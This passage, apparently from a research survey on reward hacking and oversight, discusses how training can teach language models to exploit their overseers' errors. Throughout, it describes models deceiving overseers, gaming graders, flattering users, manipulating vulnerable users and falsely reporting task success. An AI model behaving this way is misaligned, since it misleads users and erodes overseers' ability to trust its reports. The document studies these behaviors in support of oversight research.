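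A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that a student is limited mainly by the quality of its teacher and by the training objective, and that too much training makes it overfit its teacher's labels. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained to predict a quantity improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, which guarantees no improvement for a student that has learned to match its teacher.

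These results suggest that anyone reporting an overseer's accuracy should also report how well the model can predict the overseer's mistakes. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments mostly predicted them badly, which probably made the results look better than they otherwise would have.

### Whether honesty comes first, and whether it lasts

Burns and colleagues trained their students to match labels and did not use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can protect an honest model because it reinforces only the answers the model tries. Suppose an honest model gives a higher-reward false answer once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples 4,000 of its answers to questions of that kind. The chance that the false answer never appears is about 67%, and in that case its higher reward has no effect on the model. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) write in *The behavioral selection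 model for predicting AI motivations* that many current models probably finish training without engaging in some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

The order in which a model learns things can therefore matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls training "rich-get-richer" when the final solution depends on the strategies the model explores first. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries a crude trick early, gets caught a few times, and never tries the subtler version that would have escaped notice. By the same reasoning, a model might learn to be honest before it knows enough about its overseer to deceive it, and stay honest afterward.

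Cotra considers this possibility in the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay. She compares it to how children learn not to steal while they are still bad at it, and mostly grow into adults who don't look for chances to steal. She is unpersuaded for two reasons. First, early training might instill any trait that goes with high reward, such as curiosity, and even a real dislike of clever tricks would have to survive a long period in which tricks consistently earned more. Second, the model has already learned a great deal about the world from pretraining, including from papers on reinforcement learning, so it may adopt the policy of maximizing reward almost as soon as this training begins.

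The first of these replies depends on the model continuing to try tricks, and the sampling example shows why it might not. The second reply is harder to answer, but knowing what a reward is does not make a model act on that knowledge. Under Anthropic's "persona selection model", a language model also learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and the traits of one of them, the Assistant, largely determine how the finished product behaves. On that view, an honest and helpful character may need little training to bring out, which would give the task-following policy a head start. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* adds that the account may fit less well as post-training gets longer and more intensive, and that the amount of post-training grew substantially in 2025.

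Another argument for honesty is that it is simpler. A model that reports what it has worked out needs one account of the world, while a deceptive model also needs a second one for the overseer. People find elaborate lies tiring, perhaps for this reason. Cotra accepts that simplicity might decide the outcome if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. But she expects the difference in reward to be large, and notes that people lie despite the effort when the stakes are high, as undercover agents do. The disagreement is thus partly about the size of this difference, which a developer can estimate. Simplicity is some protection if deception earns a tenth of a point more, but much less if it earns ten points more over a long run.

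Some researchers are optimistic for a broader reason, which is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections, has repeatedly produced models that handle new situations better than theory suggested. Cotra replies that "better" here means the models would score well in the new situations too, which is no comfort where bad behavior can earn a high score. She would change her mind if researchers could name a capability that a model has, set up training that rewards using it, and correctly predict what particular thing the model will do instead, and if they could do this many times in different domains. Predicting which reward a model will miss is much harder than finding afterward that it missed one.

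### Selection on behavior

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner questions whether trained models pursue reward at all. In Mallen and Shlegeris's summary of his view, reward "chisels" into the network a set of patterns that each respond to particular circumstances. They borrow his example of a robot with a rule to run its grabbing movement whenever its camera detects trash near the center of the picture. Reward strengthened this rule, even though the rule doesn't refer to reward.

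Turner's point is a reason not to assume that a faulty overseer produces a model that wants approval. But the patterns that training instills may still be dishonest, because it can instill "agree with the user" as easily as "pick up the trash".

Mallen and Shlegeris try to put these positions into a single framework. They treat a network as a collection of patterns that compete for influence over its behavior, and a pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. Their example is a programming agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. They find three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

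- aiming at the reward itself, or at something very close to it;
- aiming at some later result, such as long-term power, for which the model first has to score well (they call such models schemers);
- having a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, with just the right weights.

The first two kinds of model must predict what the overseer will approve, while the third can rely on learned habits. A model that does what the developer intended does not get the maximum reward if some of the tests are wrong.

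In this framework, the outcome of training depends on each pattern's starting probability as well as its reward. The starting probability depends on pretraining, on how simple the pattern is, and on how quickly the network can compute it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to updating a belief, where the final probability depends on both the starting point and the evidence. The intended motives may therefore remain the most likely even if other patterns get more reward. They may start out far more likely, and training may end before the other patterns become more likely than they are.

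They also describe a mixed outcome, in which the intended motives could keep most of their influence while a few bad habits take over where honesty scores badly. Such a model might answer almost every question truthfully but still flatter people who share their poems and write special-case code to pass tests it knows are wrong. It would be inaccurate to describe this model as simply honest or as simply modeling its overseer.

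### Many habits or one model of the overseer

If training does teach a model to profit from its overseer's errors, the model can learn a separate habit for each kind of error or a single general model of the overseer. An illustration with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the overseer's errors fall into *K* patterns, that a habit for exploiting one pattern takes *b* bits to encode, and that a model of the overseer takes *B* bits. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so 20 bits are enough to pick one rule out of about a million. The habits together take *K* × *b* bits, and the general model is the more compact solution once

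*K* × *b* > *B*.

If each habit takes 20 bits and the overseer model takes 300, the overseer model is more compact than the habits combined when there are more than 15 patterns. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, and gradient descent does not literally count bits. The inequality is mainly useful for identifying which facts about a training run make it more or less likely to find the overseer model.

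Pretraining is the most important of them, because it may make *B* small. To predict human text, a network has to predict people's opinions, misconceptions and reactions to praise. It may therefore contain most of a model of a typical rater before any rater sees its work. Post-training would only have to connect that model to the network's answers. If this brought *B* down from 300 bits to 60, the break-even point would fall from 15 patterns to three.

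However, pretraining also makes habits easier to specify. Human text is full of flattery and confident prose, so the network may need only a few bits to switch such a habit on. With *b* at 5 bits and *B* at 60, the break-even point is back up to 12 patterns. Pretraining may help less with the odd errors of an automated checker, since a network is less likely to have read about a particular checker's bugs than about human vanity.

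The inequality also treats all patterns as equally valuable, which they rarely are. Suppose there are 25 patterns, worth a total of 60 marks in 1,000, and the five most common account for 54 of those marks. Habits for all 25 would take 500 bits, so the 300-bit overseer model looks like the better option. But habits for the top five take only 100 bits and earn 54 marks. Training might well produce those five habits and stop there, because the overseer model would take 200 more bits and earn only six more marks. Habits are also faster to run, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, since the network can act on a cue without working out what the overseer will think.

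Their main argument on the other side is that a model that predicts its overseer can earn reward immediately in a new training task, while a habit earns nothing in a task it doesn't fit. Each success also strengthens the same general pattern, so the model's gains add up across tasks, unlike those of separate habits. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the AI safety organization Redwood Research makes the related point that reward is a simple goal, and a model that aims at it directly doesn't need further reasoning about what the reward is for.

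*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about new situations into a mathematical toy model. In it, reward-seeking can start from a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor. The post presents the link between diversity and reward-seeking in real models as a hypothesis.

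Diversity in training is an imperfect remedy. Raters with different politics and blind spots might cancel out one another's errors, and Cotra agrees that a model unsure who is judging it may often act less manipulatively. But she expects it to look for clues about the rater and to fall back on tactics such as flattery that work on nearly everyone. Varied training also makes fixed rules less useful and gives the model more practice at working out what would earn the most reward in each case.

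The overseer has to vary, and varied tasks don't guarantee that it will. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, such as one fixed reward model plus test suites. A model trained on a million different programming tasks but one style of test suite may then need only one or two habits to collect nearly all the available reward. Someone judging such a run should count the distinct ways its overseers go wrong, then estimate how much reward the model can get from each and how much it could have learned about those overseers from pretraining. A general overseer model is most likely when there are many errors of similar value, made by people whose thinking is heavily represented in the pretraining data. Habits are more likely when there are few errors and most of the reward from them comes from one or two checker bugs.

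Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether current models seek reward or have a set of habits fitted to their training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains that the difference matters after training because a capable model that seeks reward has a reason to use new and more drastic ways of getting it when they become available, while a model with fitted habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. The same post concedes that selection may not be the main influence in the long run, because once AI systems can reflect on their own motives, share memories and keep learning after release, they may change in ways that no calculation about the original training would predict.

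## Measuring an overseer's errors before and after training, with and without AI help

To get the figures needed to calculate the advantage, a developer has to compare the overseer's judgments with the right answers. Researchers often do this with outputs from a model that never trained against the overseer. Far fewer repeat the comparison after a model has trained on the overseer's judgments, which is needed to show how training affects the overseer's errors.

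### The procedure

1. Collect tasks with held-out truth, such as programming problems with thorough tests, or questions that experts answered without a time limit.
2. Have the model attempt the tasks before training. Have the overseer judge the results without the held-out truth, but with the same time limit, tools and instructions as in training.
3. Calculate the false approval rate. Also calculate the false rejection rate, the share of right outputs that the overseer rejected, because it limits what a model that knows the answers can gain.
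4. Sort the errors into patterns.
5. Train the model on the overseer's judgments, keeping the held-out truth out of the reward.
6. Have the overseer judge the trained model's outputs, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 needs a fair number of wrong outputs to give a precise rate. If the true rate is 20%, the measured rate will usually be within 11 percentage points of it with a sample of 50 wrong outputs, and within 4 with a sample of 400. The developer must also not use the held-out truth to make decisions about the run. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one that does best on the held-out tasks has selected on those tasks, and needs new ones for the final measurement.

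In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) offer a method for step 4 that works on reward models. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies in a public preference dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score with the other features held constant. A harmless reply scored 2.09 points more than a harmful one, and an eloquent reply scored 0.81 points more than a plain one, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with people's choices.

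Revel and colleagues treat those choices as the truth, which is a weakness here because some of the mistakes may be the raters'. Their reward model's preferences differed from people's on 26% of pairs, but GPT-4 Turbo's preferences often matched the reward model's on the pairs where the difference was most persistent. A developer with held-out ground truth can avoid this problem by running the same regression on only the wrong outputs, to find which features make the overseer accept them.

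### Why one measurement is not enough

Suppose a model gets 400 questions wrong before training. In 360 cases the mistake is easy to see, and the overseer accepts 10% of those answers. In the other 40, the model supports its answer with an invented quotation, and the overseer accepts 90%. A wrong answer with an invented quotation is therefore nine times as likely to be rewarded as one with an obvious mistake, so training makes invented quotations more common.

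| Kind of wrong answer | Share the overseer accepts | Number before training | Accepted | Number after training | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mistake | 10% | 360 | 36 | 100 | 10 |
| Invented quotation | 90% | 40 | 36 | 300 | 270 |
| **Total** | | **400** | **72 (18%)** | **400** | **280 (70%)** |

The overseer is as good at spotting each kind of mistake as it was before training, but the false approval rate has nearly quadrupled because the model now makes the kind of mistake that the overseer misses. A rate measured on ordinary outputs therefore underestimates the rate after training. The rate for the worst pattern, 90% here, is a better guide to how high the overall rate could go, which is the main reason for sorting the errors.

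The first sample may not contain the worst pattern. A sample of 400 would probably miss a trick that appears in one wrong answer in 10,000, but a long training run could find and reinforce it.

The false approval rate can also rise simply because training made the model better at the task. The questions it still gets wrong will tend to be harder, and any overseer would miss more errors on them. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both got wrong addresses this problem. Reporting the number of wrong answers accepted also helps. If the model's wrong answers fall from 400 to 100 while the false approval rate rises from 18% to 50%, the overseer accepts 50 wrong answers instead of 72.

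### People as overseers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human judges' errors before and after the models were trained. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 freelancers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The judges' decisions were compared with held-out labels, which came from readers with no time limit for the questions and from an average of 34 official tests per program.

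Having people judge every output during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues trained the models on stand-ins for human judgment. They trained the question-answering model against one of two reward models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people usually write two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, only slightly below the correlation between two people's judgments (0.63).

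| Task and training reward | False approval rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from judgments of the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise can't be explained by the trained model's remaining errors being on harder questions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either, since the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

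The judges' comments show how the outputs misled them. The trained question-answering model made up statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative, while those the untrained model made up were irrelevant. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so judges stopped trying to read it and relied on their tests. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other copies on the true answers, and the false approval rate rose much less, which suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the increase.

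The study became a standard example of ordinary training that teaches a model to mislead, but later checks have weakened its evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the software cut each passage from several thousand tokens (word fragments) to 482, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer. Without that text, a model can do little except guess and argue well. The reward models never received the passage at all, so they could score answers only on how well they were argued.

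Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems only in the general chat preference setting, one of the three, and switched to a newer model that could process whole passages. Accuracy then rose with the reward. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts therefore may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human judging or retrain the programming model, whose training software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a hurried person who can't check a long article.

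The dispute matters because if the question-answering model had not seen the relevant text, it could not have known the right answer, and its gains did not come from exploitable errors in the strict sense. The human measurements still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue convincingly, but they are weak evidence that standard training leads a well-informed model to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

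In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on the judgments of the overseers they were studying, but those overseers were language models playing chatbot users. Some of these simulated users gave good ratings to harmful replies, such as encouragement to take a drug the user had given up. Even when only 2% of users did this, the trained model learned to recognize them from the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were often no worse than before training.

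Such a model would barely change the false approval rate averaged over all raters. If 98% of raters accept 10% of wrong or harmful replies and the other 2% accept 95%, the overall rate is 11.7%. A developer therefore needs separate rates for different kinds of rater, especially where a model can tell from the prompt who it is dealing with. The share of real users who resemble the 2% is unknown, though Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough.

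In many tasks a rater's preference is the only standard, and it may be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method psychologists call *choice blindness*. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. In four trials each, they then saw the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and had to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant picked a reply about the Devil's association with Venus, then praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

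This result undermines the common safeguard of asking raters to explain or confirm their choices, because they may give fluent explanations for choices they never made. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since a normal labeling system records the choice before anyone asks for a reason. Nobody trained a model on these people's judgments, either.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Nine of them almost always objected when the experimenter calmly attributed the wrong choice to them. When the experimenter named their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical judge did so about 91% of the time. A model that can address its judge could learn to apply the same pressure.

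### Reward models

A reward model can turn raters' random errors into systematic ones. In a further experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would catch. Reversing 50% left no information about quality in the labels, but the correlation between the reward model's scores and reply length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A policy can easily learn this preference for long replies.

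Labeling errors did more harm on pairs where the two replies were close in quality than on pairs where one was clearly better. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed which reply the reward model scored higher on 40% of pairs, while reversing the labels on the clearest 30% changed it on 23%. Raters' preferences are probably also least stable when the replies are close in quality.

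*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) can be used to measure a reward model's errors before training. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right reply and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score. The top-ranked reward model did so on 84.6% of the factual questions, but on only 66.3% of prompts with a precise instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". The replies are fixed, so these scores measure the reward model's errors before any model has learned to exploit them. Malik and colleagues warn that choosing the highest-scoring reward model does not guarantee a good model after training. In their training runs, results could be much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families.

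In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap between score and quality grows as a model is optimized harder for the score. They needed a true score for a huge number of outputs, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labeled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, called *proxies*, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes *n* replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

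Gao and colleagues plot true quality against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The gain in true quality for best-of-n sampling is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α reflects how quickly optimization improves quality at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5 and is back to zero at *d* = 5. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see steady progress even while quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n*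 up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimized further before quality fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between proxy score and true quality. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable models to exploit a grader faster, but only two sizes were compared, and Gao and colleagues describe both models as too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

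A more basic limit is that the experiment treats the stand-in's labels as the truth, so the measured gap includes only the proxy's departures from them. In a real training run, the labels contain people's mistakes too. A perfect reward model would reproduce those mistakes, and the gap that Gao and colleagues measured would be zero while the AI model kept learning to exploit the raters.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question of data, which the earlier formulas left open. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

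σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is how much replies vary in quality, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, moving the model further from its starting point can't raise the limit, and the developer risks rewarding the proxy's errors instead.

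Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted curve over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The curve fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They selected and reweighted existing replies rather than training a language model, so the curve still needs to be checked in a real training run with human labels. For someone judging a training process, the curve suggests asking how far the model has moved relative to the amount of preference data used to train its reward model.

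### Adding AI help

AI help can change which errors an overseer makes, so a developer has to measure them again with that help, both before and after training. Most studies measure errors only on fixed outputs.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique code. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented bugs. People who worked with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Invented bugs lead an overseer to reject good code. The false approval rate doesn't count these errors, so a developer needs to measure the false rejection rate too. McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing model against reviewers who had this help, so the study can't show whether such a model would learn to write bugs that the critic misses.

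In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a strong language model debate a question about a story, arguing for opposite answers, and a judge who could not read the whole story picked the winner. Both people and weaker models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single advocate. The debaters did not train on the judges' verdicts, so this result also concerns fixed outputs, although the arguments were partly selected for persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues note that most work on AI help for human judges has not tested that help on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training would favor.

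An AI-assisted overseer also has to notice when the help is wrong. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this in *EduPanel*. They had 12 experienced teachers score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, each from 1 to 5. The teachers first worked alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores to be wrong by at least two points.

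The teachers caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The teachers had been warned that the assistant could be wrong, so people without a warning might catch fewer. The help seemed useful on scores that Dong and colleagues had not altered, where the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the reference scores came only from people who had not seen the AI's opinion. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because no group scored twice without help.

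The teachers also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but raters who rely on the same assistant also tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake that every rater shares is easier for a model to learn than 12 different ones. *EduPanel* can't show whether that happened, because the videos were fixed, no model trained on the teachers' scores, and the planted errors were in the AI's advice, not in the videos. The 44% measures how well people catch bad help, which is only one part of how well they catch bad outputs.

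Two experiments trained a model against an overseer with AI help, with different results. In Kenton and colleagues' work on debate training, the AI judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when a critic assisted it. Williams and colleagues added AI judges that removed problematic conversations from the training data. This reduced the harmful behavior in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed. The two kinds of help are quite different, since a critic argues about each output before the verdict, while a filter only discards what it recognizes as problematic. Both experiments used AI systems in place of human overseers. A direct test with people would train one model on the judgments of unaided raters and another on the judgments of raters with AI help, then compare both against the same held-out ground truth.

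### When nobody has the right answers

Much of what people ask of AI models, such as advice, research plans or long reports, has no answer key. A developer can still create some held-out truth by planting errors in good outputs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026) did this with 500 difficult requests. They had a model damage a good answer to each request in four ways, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a command. A large model and a small one then tried to repair the damage, with and without a hint from a simulated user.

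Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the version written with a hint had fixed the error, and asked a strong AI judge which version was better. The judge preferred the fixed version 80.9% of the time when the small model had written the repairs, but only 54.6% of the time when the large model had. Part of the difference arises because the errors that a larger model can't fix unaided are harder. This is still worrying, because it suggests that AI judges are weakest on the problems that AI models can't solve. In a separate test, a model acting as judge was right 87.7% of the time about errors it could repair without a hint, and 72.2% about errors it could repair only with one.

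Planted errors show how often an overseer misses known errors in a fixed set of outputs. They can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and a model may learn to make these during training. To measure the overseer's errors on a trained model's outputs when the correct answers aren't known, a developer can pay for much better judgment on a small sample, for instance from specialists who have a week and full access to the sources instead of raters who have three minutes. Any output that the ordinary overseer accepts and the specialists show to be wrong is a false approval. The measured rate of false approvals is probably too low, because the specialists will miss some errors too.

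Repeated ratings are cheaper but give the developer less information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests asking people to rate the same item again and randomizing item order. If the ratings change, the errors are at least partly random, but if they stay the same, the raters may be right or may all be making the same systematic error. This check can therefore measure how much of the disagreement is noise, but it can't detect the errors that reward a model for modeling its overseer.

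Sometimes the overseer errs because it sees only part of what happened. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the reservation system failed, but the simulated user never saw the error message, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about such cases. Their evaluator knows that its view is partial, so its rating is the average value of the things that might have happened. An invented example with three ways of repairing a computer illustrates the possible consequences.

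| What the agent does | True value | Value the evaluator assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault and leaves a messy log | 8 | 6 |
| Leaves part of the fault and hides the error messages | 5 | 9 |
| Repairs slightly less and spends the time explaining its work | 7 | 7 |

The best choice is the first row, which the evaluator underrates by 2 points. An agent that maximizes the evaluator's rating would hide the error messages, and the evaluator would overrate its work by 4 points. If the agent couldn't hide them, it would choose the third row. The evaluator would then judge the work accurately, but the work would be worth a point less than the best available.

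Lang and colleagues show that such training can go wrong in only two ways. If the highest-rated policy is not also the truly best one, then on average it must make the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy does, underestimate it less, or both. Switching from the best policy to the highest-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true value, so the difference between rating and value must grow, and that difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Lang and colleagues call the harmful increase in overestimates *deceptive inflation*, and they use *overjustification* for cases where the agent gives up real value to correct an underestimate. Neither term implies that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

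The theorem describes the highest-rated policy, which training may never reach. But the arithmetic behind it applies to any before-and-after comparison, even one with no held-out truth. For outputs that are simply right or wrong,

approval = accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false approval rate.

If approval rises during training, then accuracy has risen, the overseer rejects fewer right outputs, or it accepts more wrong ones. The developer can't tell which from the approval figures alone. If the developer has independent reasons to think that accuracy has not changed, the rise must come from one or both of the changes in the overseer's errors.

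Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer could correct the ratings by working out what the evaluator saw and believed. This sometimes recovers the true values, but usually several different sets of values would have produced the same ratings, and more ratings of the same kind won't rule any of them out. The developer then needs ratings from evaluators who can see more. For example, a developer could show one group of evaluators the agent's report and another group the full record, including every failed command, and compare their ratings of the same work before and after training. If the gap between the two groups' ratings widens, the model has probably learned to look better to people who can't see everything it did.

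## Testing what a model follows by changing its beliefs about the grader

A rise in the false approval rate shows that training has adapted a model to its overseer's mistakes, but not whether the model predicts the overseer or has only learned habits. Behavior is even less informative when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, because a policy that follows the task and one that models the overseer then act the same way.

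The two policies would lead to different behavior if the model came to believe that the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, change a model's beliefs about the grader and measure reward-seeking by the resulting change in behavior. A high score on a task is not enough to show reward-seeking in this sense, since the boat-racing agent that circled for points had no beliefs about a grader to change. The measurement applies only to the kind of task tested. The same model might flatter chat users out of habit but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

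### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The experiment needs choices where the model has no strong reason to prefer one side. Højmark and colleagues picked three matters of style in the programming language Python:

- building a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop;
- putting text in double or single quotation marks;
- catching an error and carrying on, or stopping the program at once.

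The researchers then finetune two copies of the model. Copy A learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers loops. Copy B learns the reverse. Both copies write programs for the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

| What the model follows | Copy A (grader rewards comprehensions, developer prefers loops) | Copy B (grader rewards loops, developer prefers comprehensions) | A's rate of comprehensions minus B's |
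|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | Positive |
| The developer | Loops | Comprehensions | Negative |
| A habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Zero |

A single copy that wrote comprehensions might be following the grader or might always write them, which is why the test needs two.

The researchers instill the beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*. They write a description of a world in which the belief is true, and a language model extracts facts from it and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The copy learns to predict this text, as in pretraining. One document, the script of a programming video, reports that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. Another is the transcript of a company meeting where a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive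 on the moral importance of double quotes. Each copy trains on two sets of documents, one for each authority, matched in number and length. The documents describe what the authorities want but leave out how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate such a description.

The experiment uses four authorities: the grader, the worldwide community of people who program with AI assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law. Højmark and colleagues expect a capable model to already have concepts of who scores it, who talks to it and who trains it, so the documents only need to attach a new preference to each. The EU law serves as a control because it has no such role in the model's situation.

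### Why one belief misleads

In an earlier, simpler design, the documents described only one authority's preference. Højmark and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority. It failed because behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

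Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. A model whose only goal is to help its users could reason in the same way, since users probably like a style that the grader rewards. If the test changes only the model's belief about the grader, even a task-following policy could shift toward the grader's preference. Giving the model a second belief, that users have the opposite preference, blocks this inference, because a model that believes users prefer loops can't be writing comprehensions for their sake.

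### The gap in log-odds

The simplest measure of the gap is a difference between two percentages. However, a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A model that already writes comprehensions 97% of the time can't shift toward them by more than three points, however closely it follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore also use *log-odds*. If a style appears in a share *p* of programs, its log-odds are

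logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. If *f* is a style and *R* is the rate at which it appears, the gap is

Δ = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, other authority wants the opposite) − logit *R*(grader wants the opposite, other authority wants *f*).

If copy A uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and copy B in 50%, then Δ = ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 2.20. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more, and a negative Δ means it follows the other authority more. The researchers average Δ over the three styles and over many tasks. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so they add one imaginary program with the style and one without it before calculating each rate, which turns 300 out of 300 into 301 out of 302.

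### Checking the test on models with known aims

The gap is useful only if it identifies the authority that a model follows. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To create the training examples, they gave the original model tasks in which the authorities' written preferences conflicted, and told it which authority to side with. They kept the attempts in which it did so, then had its reasoning rewritten to present pleasing that authority as the model's own goal. When asked directly, the trained models named their intended authority 99%, 82% and 94% of the time, respectively.

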